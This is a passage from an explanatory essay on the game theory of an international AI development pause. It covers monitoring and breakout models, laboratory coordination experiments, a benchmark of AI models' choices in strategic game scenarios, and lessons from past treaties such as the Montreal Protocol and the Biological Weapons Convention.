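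If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be 13.8 months, longer than the leader ever has, and the states could not reach an agreement at all. Delays also make cooperation harder to sustain. If a state needed two months to restart its program after discovering a breakout, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

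Gan finds that cooperation could last longer, until month 25.5, if the verified terms required the follower to match the leader's safety research, because a mutual pause would then be less dangerous and therefore worth more. In Gan's model, the window for cooperation shrinks only because computing power grows. A treaty that froze computing power along with capabilities would therefore keep the window from shrinking, but inspectors would also have to look for hidden chips.

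### How far to trust the dates

All these dates come from illustrative inputs. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, and that the other national values are also illustrative. The pace of development comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements of the United States and China.

A breakout is harder to deter when the two states are more equal. In the main example, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. That source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to erase a six-month lead. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window, so the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

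Gan also assumes that a follower wins its prize by overtaking the paused leader. In the simulation, however, a follower that broke out at the start would later lose its lead. Even if the leader noticed nothing and waited the full 36 months, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The follower's breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

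Higher risk does not always help cooperation. The scenario behind the model assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and a 2.3 percent chance after a full 36-month pause. With those figures, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The prisoner's dilemma has become a game of chicken. Only after about six months of safety research would a race be safe enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation would then last until month 10.4.

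Monitoring that is strong enough to deter a breakout may still be too weak to stop one. At the 32 percent minimum, a state that breaks out anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than the states in the example would pay for. An agreement with only the minimum monitoring could restrain a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it would offer little protection against one that overestimated its chances or cared much more about winning.

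### Reassurance and response

Monitoring reassures states in an assurance game, while in a prisoner's dilemma it has to trigger a response to cheating. Gan's example shows how the two are connected. Suppose the states have paid for enough monitoring to give a 40 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. Leaving out that cost, which no longer affects their choices, the expected payoffs are:

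| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.76, 2.32 |
| Leader advances | 2.32, 0.76 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The prospect of a response has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Each state does better to pause if the other does, but Gan points out that a mutual race is still an equilibrium. A state will pause only if it is at least 57 percent sure that its rival will too. If the chance of discovery were 45 percent, it would need to be only 43 percent sure. If the chance were 32 percent, the minimum needed to deter cheating, it would have to be certain, because cheating would then benefit it as much as complying. States that buy only enough monitoring to deter a breakout would therefore still have to convince each other that they meant to comply.

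States also have different reasons to accept inspectors in the two games. In an assurance game, a state that wants a pause gains by proving it has stopped, because its rival will then stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state wants to inspect its rival without being inspected, so both have to accept inspection as part of a bargain.

False alarms are dangerous when monitoring triggers a response. Gan assumes that every finding is true. If inspectors instead wrongly reported a breakout in 1 percent of months, and each report restarted the race, the chance that a false alarm would end the agreement before month 18.9 would be about 17 percent. A state could wait for confirmation, but that would use up part of the response window.

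### When it is safer to know a rival's strength

Inspections may also reveal how capable a rival is, which can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to that model, so the state with the better program does not always win. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

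One model compares races in which states know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or both sides'. States that know nobody's capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Knowing the rival's capabilities as well can make the race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less if they discover that they are far apart but cut corners on safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close.

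The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In one of their simulations, with very hostile rivals, it becomes the stronger effect at a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 95 percent. Below that level, it is safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities.

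Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information about the Soviet program might have prevented that buildup. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 started a space race by revealing that the two countries were close. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases show that both effects are possible, but not how common either is.

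They think races become more decisive over time, because researchers learn what it takes to succeed. If so, it would be safest to share information about AI capabilities early, before states know how close they are to the goal. Late in a race, inspectors might do better to report only whether a state was complying, not how far it had progressed. But the model doesn't include agreements. Under an agreement, states also need to know how long they would have to respond to a breakout, and Gan's results show that this depends on the rival's capabilities and computing power.

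A state's position affects how carefully it develops a technology and also whether it will take risks with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that if two rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state will not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

### When rivals can sabotage each other

The models above let a state respond to its rival only by speeding up or slowing down. In Root's model of competition between the United States and China, states can also sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the one-shot version is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states commit sabotage in equilibrium.

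Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible. Each makes the competition more unstable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play makes it easier for countries to stay cautious because they can respond to each other. Wonder weapons could explain the difference, since they might leave a betrayed state unable to respond.

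The possibility of sabotage also makes monitoring more dangerous for the state being inspected. An inspector who can confirm that a data center is idle also knows where it is and how its owner protects it. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's game leaves this danger out and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In the main example, at the start of the pause, the agreement is worth 0.64 more to each state than a race. A state would refuse inspections if they exposed it to expected losses greater than that.

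Root finds that cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'. Inspections would then have to prove that a state was complying without showing its rival where to strike.

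## Experiments with human players and simulated crises

Models of an AI race usually assume that each player works out its best choice and expects its rival to do the same, but real people often do neither. Economists study what people do instead by paying volunteers to play games, including several that might describe a limit on AI.

### Choosing which game to play

Negotiators can ask states for direct restraint, which leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma, or for something cruder that creates a tipping game. Barrett and Dannenberg gave this choice to 300 German students in groups of five. In each round, a player handed in either a red card, which helped the group, or a black card, which did not. A token was worth €0.10, and the payoffs in tokens were:

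| Red cards from the other four players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: player hands in red | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dilemma: player hands in black | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tipping game: player hands in red | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Tipping game: player hands in black | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the dilemma, black always pays 3 more. In the tipping game, red pays more once three of the others choose it, but the best possible result is 8 instead of 10. In a second version of the tipping game, full cooperation paid 10, as in the dilemma.

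Each group voted on which game to play and then played it for five rounds, four times in all. When the tipping game could also pay 10, 11 of 20 groups chose it in the first vote and the other nine switched to it in the next. When it could pay only 8, all 20 groups started with the dilemma and ten never left it. In the dilemma, the share of red cards handed in fell from 62 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the last. In the groups that voted for the tipping game, everyone was soon handing in red cards.

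Groups that cooperated relatively well in the dilemma were less likely to leave it, so their partial success cost them money. Some of the students who stayed blamed their teammates but still recommended the dilemma to future players. A voluntary AI limit that worked moderately well could similarly discourage governments from trying a cruder but enforceable one.

Voting also let players signal their intentions, since it made little sense to vote for the tipping game and then hand in black. In another 20 groups, players had to try both games before their first vote. Five of these groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never voted for it. States might likewise give up on a tipping treaty after one failed attempt, so they would need good evidence that enough others were about to join.

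### When nobody knows where the danger begins

An AI limit should stop development before systems become uncontrollable, but nobody knows exactly at what level of capability that would happen. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. They divided 500 students into groups of ten and gave each student €31, of which €11 could be spent on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few to reach a threshold, each member lost €15.

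Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range after they had bought their chips. Before buying chips, players made pledges, which they were free to break.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe (out of 10) | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain, and 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
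| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 for certain, and 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

Theory predicts this sharp drop. Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one fewer. The player would save €0.95, the price of an expensive chip minus the €0.05 it pays back. If the group knows the threshold, the missing chip causes a catastrophe and costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, the missing chip adds a 10 percent risk, for an expected loss of €1.50, so the player should still buy it. With a range of 20 chips, the expected loss is €0.75, so the player is better off not buying it.

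The players are in a coordination game when the range is below 15.8 chips and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is above that. Even with the widest range, each player would have ended with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, compared with €20 if everyone had bought only the cheap ones.

This is a bad sign for an AI limit that relies only on fear of an unknown danger point. But the effect of uncertainty depends on how large the loss is. If a catastrophe had cost each player €100 instead of €15, players would have had an incentive to hold back chips only at an uncertainty range of about 105 chips, wider than any in the experiment. A government that thought AI could destroy its country might therefore have reason to keep to a limit even if it were very unsure where the danger begins. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter less, since Barrett and Dannenberg found in an earlier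 experiment that it did not affect cooperation.

Groups that know the threshold may still miss it when reaching it requires a large sacrifice. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a similar game online with 750 adults in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens worth £0.50 each, contributed over ten rounds, and lost 90 percent of what was left if the group missed the threshold. When groups knew the threshold was 100 tokens, half of their combined tokens, all of them reached it. When they knew it was 150, only 64 percent did. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28 percent reached 150.

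Some groups believed until halfway through the game that the threshold was between 50 and 150, and then learned that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed much more after this warning, but only 36 percent of them reached 150. Clear evidence about dangerous AI could also arrive too late to produce enough restraint. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

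Barrett and Dannenberg also tested whether reviewing each other's pledges helps players, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, players who could do this set higher goals and promised more, but contributed barely more than they would have otherwise. Governments that published and reviewed each other's AI safety pledges might get the same result if they had no way to respond to broken promises.

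### Linking restraint to trade

In their trade experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg let 600 students, again in groups of five, choose whether to link trade to a public good. In a linked game, contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other. The students played 25 rounds, and each token was worth €0.04. Some groups had more to gain from trade than others.

Groups also used different rules for deciding whether to link. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed linkage on everyone. Under the multilateral rule, linkage needed three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was less so. Everyone who had voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds. By the last set of rounds, the results were:

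| Value of trade | Rule | Groups that linked | Contributions in linked groups | Tokens per round, linked | Tokens per round, not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unilateral | 80% | 94% | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| High | Multilateral | 95% | 99% | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Low | Unilateral | 75% | 72% | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Low | Multilateral | 75% | 100% | 14.0 | 10.2 |

Linkage was riskiest when trade was less valuable and a single player could impose linkage on the group. All 20 groups in that treatment tried it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When coordination failed, players lost some of their gains from trade without getting much of the public good. For example, a player who contributed with only one other player got 5 tokens in the linked game but would have gotten 8 if the issues had been separate. In 15 of the 18 cases where coordination failed under the unilateral rule, the group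 either kept failing or gave up on linkage.

Groups using the multilateral rule took longer to try linkage but did better once they tried it. The commitment to contribute under that rule seems to have made the difference. In other treatments, a majority could vote to adopt linkage but its supporters could still withhold their contributions, and these groups did no better than those using the unilateral rule.

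If a few countries cut off chip sales to everyone who refused an AI limit, they might therefore start a trade conflict without getting much restraint. Restrictions that took effect only after enough countries had committed to the limit would be safer. But in the experiment, players who had committed could not back out. Barrett and Dannenberg justify this rule on the grounds that treaties in force are legally binding. A legal obligation is a weaker guarantee than a rule players cannot break, particularly if a state can develop AI in secret.

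### Pairs and large groups

Laboratory experiments show how fragile a large weakest-link agreement can be. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked each player to pick a number from 1 to 7. A player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number picked in the group, minus $0.10 times the player's own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7, but only $0.70 if everyone picked 1. Nobody could gain by picking a lower number than the rest of the group.

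Nevertheless, every group of 14 to 16 players did badly, with the lowest number falling to 1 within ten rounds. Most pairs that stayed together, however, ended up picking 7.

Small doubts about each member compound here too. To prefer 7 over 1, a player in a pair needs to be only 50 percent sure of one partner, but a player in a group of 16 needs to be about 95 percent sure of each of the others. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about what others will do.

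Communication can reduce this uncertainty when players have no reason to lie. In experiments where one player could send another a written message before acting, pairs playing a stag hunt usually reached the better outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders usually promised to cooperate, but neither they nor their partners cooperated very often.

Large groups can also coordinate well if they start small. The economist Roberto Weber showed this in 2006 by starting with a few players who coordinated well and gradually adding newcomers who knew the group's history. Some of these groups still coordinated well when they were large. In *One Step at a Time*, groups also coordinated better on a high contribution when the required amount rose gradually than when it was high from the start or rose in one jump.

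These results are encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China if restraint is an assurance game. Each side would have only one partner to worry about and could build confidence by watching the other. If restraint is a prisoner's dilemma, a small group and good communication would not be enough.

The experiments suggest building a universal agreement by starting with the two powers and letting other countries join after they have seen the limit work, but a capable outsider could race in the meantime. Starting with a loose cap and tightening it might also build confidence. However, it would allow more development before the cap became strict, and Downs and colleagues' warning about easy treaties would apply to the early years of compliance.

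### Students are not governments

These results may not apply to AI because the players were mostly students risking small sums of money. Governments have expert advisers and intelligence agencies, and can negotiate for months. They also face pressure from domestic interests, which the players did not. The political scientist Jessica Green told Inside Climate News that the fossil fuel industry's hold over politics is the main obstacle to climate action. AI companies could influence their governments in a similar way.

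The experiments compare similar people playing under different rules. Students may be more or less cooperative than government ministers, but that would not explain why students who knew the threshold did so much better than students who did not. The direction of an effect is therefore more informative than the exact percentages. Only 36 percent of one set of groups reached a target, and that figure is a poor guide to the odds of an AI treaty, but the experiments still give negotiators reason to worry about uncertainty and large groups.

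The effect of uncertainty about the threshold also follows from a calculation that any player weighing costs and benefits could make. A government with good advisers may be more likely than a student to make it. Among Hurlstone and colleagues' participants, who were adults aged 18 to 79, uncertainty made success less likely when the threshold was high but did not reduce contributions when it was lower.

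Barrett and Dannenberg offer a historical parallel to the groups that stuck with the prisoner's dilemma. Negotiators tried for more than 50 years to limit oil discharges at sea before they switched to an equipment standard for tankers. Barrett and Dannenberg picked the case because it fit, so it shows that governments can make the same mistake as students, but not that they usually do.

This reply doesn't show how governments would behave when facing a possible catastrophe. Higher stakes would increase both the fear of disaster and the temptation to gain a decisive advantage, and no experimenter can reproduce either. Governments could also coordinate better than strangers in a laboratory, who often cannot talk to each other.

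### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing exercises can include more of what governments would face. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies that compete, negotiate and respond to crises as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

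Racing tended to make the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, but these then came under strain. Corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity was crucial, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

Some of these problems are easy to miss in a model with two states and two choices. For example, a government may sign an agreement in good faith and then struggle to make its companies comply.

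The exercises cannot show how likely any of this is. The facilitators were drawing on experience, not comparing groups randomly assigned to different rules. The designers also decided how dangerous AI would be and what each team could do, which affects whether racing looks attractive. Running the same scenario many times, with inspections in half the games, would better test whether monitoring makes agreements last.

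### How AI models choose

AI models can play far more games than people can. *GT-HarmBench* tests 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios, most of which resemble one of the games used to describe AI restraint. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each model mostly played against itself, and the researchers measured how often it chose what was best for both sides together.

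| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |

The models differed widely in how often they cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus almost always cooperated and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. Some models also responded oddly to the incentives. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, where a player gains by betraying its partner, but in only 31 percent of stag hunts, where a player does best by cooperating if its partner does too.

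How the researchers described a game also affected the models' choices. When they presented the prisoner's dilemma as payoffs without a story, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91 percent of the time on average. A model's willingness to cooperate in a realistic scenario may therefore reflect its response to the story more than its evaluation of the payoffs.

The researchers then changed the prompts for six of the models to include institutions that might help. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each player, raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 percent. Messages and contracts helped less overall, and in chicken they backfired by reassuring models that the other side would give way. Those models often refused to give way themselves, and the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6 percent to 26 percent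 with messages and 38 percent with contracts.

These tests cannot show which game governments are playing. An AI model wrote the scenarios to match particular games, so the payoffs were assumptions. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. The results matter more directly if officials ask AI models for advice during a crisis. Two governments could then get opposite recommendations because they used different models or described the same situation differently.

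## What past treaties needed in order to hold

Governments have tried to solve similar problems before. The four cases below (counting the two main climate treaties as one) differ in how states' contributions combined and in what happened to states that refused or cheated.

| | Game | Supply | Monitoring | Sanctions | Participation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Prisoner's dilemma turned into a tipping game | Aggregate effort | National reports and measurements of the air | Trade ban with non-members | Nearly every state | Production of the main chemicals almost ended |
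| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Prisoner's dilemma | Aggregate effort | National emissions reports | A penalty that violators had to impose on themselves | Wide, but few states had to cut emissions | Global emissions kept rising |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Prisoner's dilemma | Aggregate effort | National reports | None | Nearly every state, through voluntary pledges | Pledges too weak for the agreed goal |
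| Smallpox eradication (completed 1980) | Assurance game for most countries | Weakest link | Searches for cases | None | Every country with the disease | Success |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Prisoner's dilemma for states that want the weapons | Mutual restraint | No inspections | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Most states | A huge secret Soviet program |

### The Montreal Protocol

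The Montreal Protocol penalized free riding on other countries' efforts to save the ozone layer. It banned trade between members and non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals and products containing them. According to Inside Climate News, each new member shrank the market for countries outside the treaty, until they had little choice but to join.

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, and those states together had to account for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. No state therefore had to make cuts until the countries that made up most of the market had joined, and non-members stood to lose most of their trading partners as soon as the ban began.

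Barrett argues that the threat was credible because the ban also protected the members. Without it, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts. In Barrett's account, the threat worked without members ever having to carry it out.

The Montreal Protocol limited consumption as well as production, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals. An AI limit that covered only training would leave a similar gap, because companies in member states could rent access to a forbidden model trained abroad.

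Poor countries had to reach the same final limits as rich ones, but they got more time and, from 1990, money. By July 2007, rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into a fund that covered poor countries' costs of complying.

Barrett concedes that conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favorable. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly by causing skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market. AI developers would have less reason to welcome a limit unless they could sell substitutes for the systems it banned.

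### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average in 2008–2012, and required no cuts from developing countries. It could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized countries that produced at least 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. But countries that stayed out faced no trade restrictions, so this threshold mostly gave reluctant states bargaining power.

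The United States, with about 36 percent of the group's emissions, refused to ratify. The treaty then could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 percent. Russia had little to lose by joining, since its limit was its 1990 level of emissions and its emissions in 2005 were 29 percent below that. Barrett adds that Canada and Japan would not ratify without generous credit for the carbon their land and forests absorbed. Each concession brought in more countries but made the treaty achieve less.

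The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for breaking its emissions limits was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next period's limits needed that country's consent, so it could insist on a limit loose enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse to take part. In 2005 Canada emitted about 30 percent more than its target allowed, and it later withdrew.

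Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the injured party could itself punish the violator. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American products, such as Florida citrus, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

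Adding a strong penalty to the Kyoto Protocol might not have saved it. Barrett argues that a treaty must get states to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially, and that meeting one of these requirements tends to make another harder to meet. For example, states that face real penalties may insist on looser limits so that they never incur them.

The Paris Agreement let each state choose its own target. Barrett describes it as self-enforcing because it is voluntary. In 2015 he judged that the pledges could keep warming below the agreed limit of 2°C only if a technological breakthrough made emissions fall sharply from around 2030. The United States has since left the agreement twice without penalty under it. Governments could probably negotiate a similar AI agreement fairly quickly, but it would give a state that feared its rival no reason to slow down.

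### Smallpox eradication

When the campaign to eradicate smallpox began, the disease was killing more than a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also stood to gain, because they could stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate the people around him, smallpox might have survived.

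Smallpox eradication was an assurance game for most countries, so they did not need threats to take part, but some of them lacked the capacity. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) finds that success depended on help from other countries, and that the campaign nearly failed for lack of money even though its benefits were more than 400 times its costs. *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes the shortage to free riding among the donors.

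Eliminating the disease was a weakest-link problem, but paying for the campaign was more like chicken. Each rich country preferred paying to seeing the campaign fail, but would rather another country paid. An AI limit could face the same problem if some governments needed help to inspect data centers on their territory. That help would cost a tiny amount compared with a catastrophe, but each rich government might still wait for another to pay.

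A weakest-link effort also needs a working government everywhere it matters. Barrett suggests in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* that eradicating smallpox would probably have been impossible after Somalia's government fell in 1991. Collapsed states are less of a threat to an AI limit, because they are unlikely to build frontier systems themselves.

Eradication made smallpox a more effective weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating against it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that the Soviet Union had produced tons of the virus for military use. An AI pause could create a similar temptation, because a state that races can get further ahead when other states hold back more completely.

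### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation within a year but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

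The two superpowers seem to have been playing different games. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it saw little military use for them, so it could accept a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union valued the weapons enough to build them while its main rival held back, as a state in a prisoner's dilemma would, and one such government is enough to defeat an agreement that relies on trust.

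In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would not catch cheaters and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Biological weapons are hard to inspect for because laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines.

### What states write into their treaties

Four cases cannot show what is typical. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2013), in *What's left out and why?*, studied a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. A third of them contained formal punishment provisions, but the share varied widely:

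| Subject | Agreements | With formal punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 46% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 17% |
| Environment | 43 | 9% |

The low figure for security is surprising, because one might expect states to write in the strongest punishments where defection is most dangerous. Koremenos's chapter *Punishment provisions* (2016) quotes the political scientist Charles Lipson, who argued in 1984 that security cooperation is fragile because a state that defects may put its rival at an immediate and overwhelming disadvantage, which is also the fear about an AI breakout.

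In Koremenos's statistical model, agreements are on average 29 percentage points more likely to include formal punishment when members have an incentive to cheat, and 43 points more likely when governments may struggle to keep their promises later, for instance because domestic politics change. Two-party agreements are 20 points less likely to include it, since each side can retaliate without organizing anyone else.

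From the model's coefficients, one can estimate what would be normal for an AI limit, if it counts as a security agreement:

| Problems the agreement faces | Many members | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 2% |
| Incentive to cheat | 45% | 12% |
| Incentive to cheat and doubts about future governments | 90% | 61% |

So if the United States and China worried only about cheating, a treaty between them without a punishment clause would not be unusual. If each also doubted that the other's next government would keep the agreement, they would probably include such a clause, judging by the sample.

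States respond to secrecy mainly with monitoring. Koremenos (2016), in *Monitoring provisions*, finds that uncertainty about what other states are doing makes states much more likely to set up a system for collecting information. This uncertainty had no statistically clear effect on punishment provisions. About 60 percent of all the agreements studied call for monitoring, compared with 89 percent of those on disarmament.

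States sometimes punish violations informally. Koremenos identified 13 agreements that lacked punishment provisions even though the model predicted them. Their members had more varied political systems and more unequal military power than the members of agreements that had the predicted provisions. Koremenos argues that powerful states like to decide case by case whom to punish and how. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was not in the sample, also has no formal punishment clause, but powerful states have punished several members for violating it.

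These figures cover what states write into treaties, not whether those provisions work. In Koremenos's data, the Biological Weapons Convention counts as having formal punishment because members can complain to the Security Council, but that provision did not stop the Soviet biological weapons program.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine the danger that inspections will show a rival how to attack. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating without leaving the inspected state vulnerable to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

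The model has two states, A and B, that divide something of value in every period, and B may try to arm in secret. Suppose the whole future is worth 10 today, with a discount factor of 0.9. Without an agreement, A attacks before B can arm. A gets 5, B gets 3, and the war destroys the remaining 2. If B managed to arm first, it could get 8. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success.

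B expects to gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8 from one secret attempt to arm, compared with being attacked. An agreement can offer B at most 2 for complying, which is the amount a war would destroy. B loses this reward if A catches the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because A would then see that B had armed. B therefore complies if A has at least a 31 percent chance of catching a failed attempt. If each attempt had a 40 percent chance of success instead of 20, A would need a 91 percent chance of catching a failed one.

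Inspections can also make an attack more valuable to A. For the agreement to hold, A must prefer it to attacking, and B must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. With a 20 percent chance of success per attempt, both conditions can hold only if inspections raise the value of an attack from 5 to at most 6.1. With a 40 percent chance, the limit is 5.1. If B can arm faster, inspectors need to see more but can safely reveal less.

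Coe and Vaynman apply the theory to several cases, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the agency that hid the weapons programs, but that agency also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

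Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily see them under construction, so the treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only intrusive inspections could have kept track of them. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how weak its defenses were.

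The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that better inspections can make an agreement possible. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

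Coe and Vaynman's model is encouraging for AI because it implies that some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. The tamper-resistant chips that Aarne and Petrie propose might come close to this kind of inspection if they could prove, without revealing what else a data center had done, that it had not trained a forbidden model. But both governments would have to trust the chips, and neither would want to rely on hardware that its rival had designed.

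The model also assumes that a state can make only modest progress in arming before its rival can respond. An AI breakout might happen too quickly for a response, in which case even perfect monitoring would warn the rival too late.

Another objection is that the dangers of inspection matter only once governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. Coe and Vaynman can explain why negotiations fail over inspections, but two governments that each expect to win an AI race may never start negotiating.

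### How much time there is to respond

The ozone treaty could survive slow detection of violations. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The violation went on for years but delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, because the damage depends on the total amount released over decades.

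A similar delay could ruin an AI limit. In Gan's main example, the leading state never has more than 12 months to discover a breakout, so monitoring that took six years to reveal a violation would be far too slow. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for even longer, and it was far larger than an AI project might need to be.

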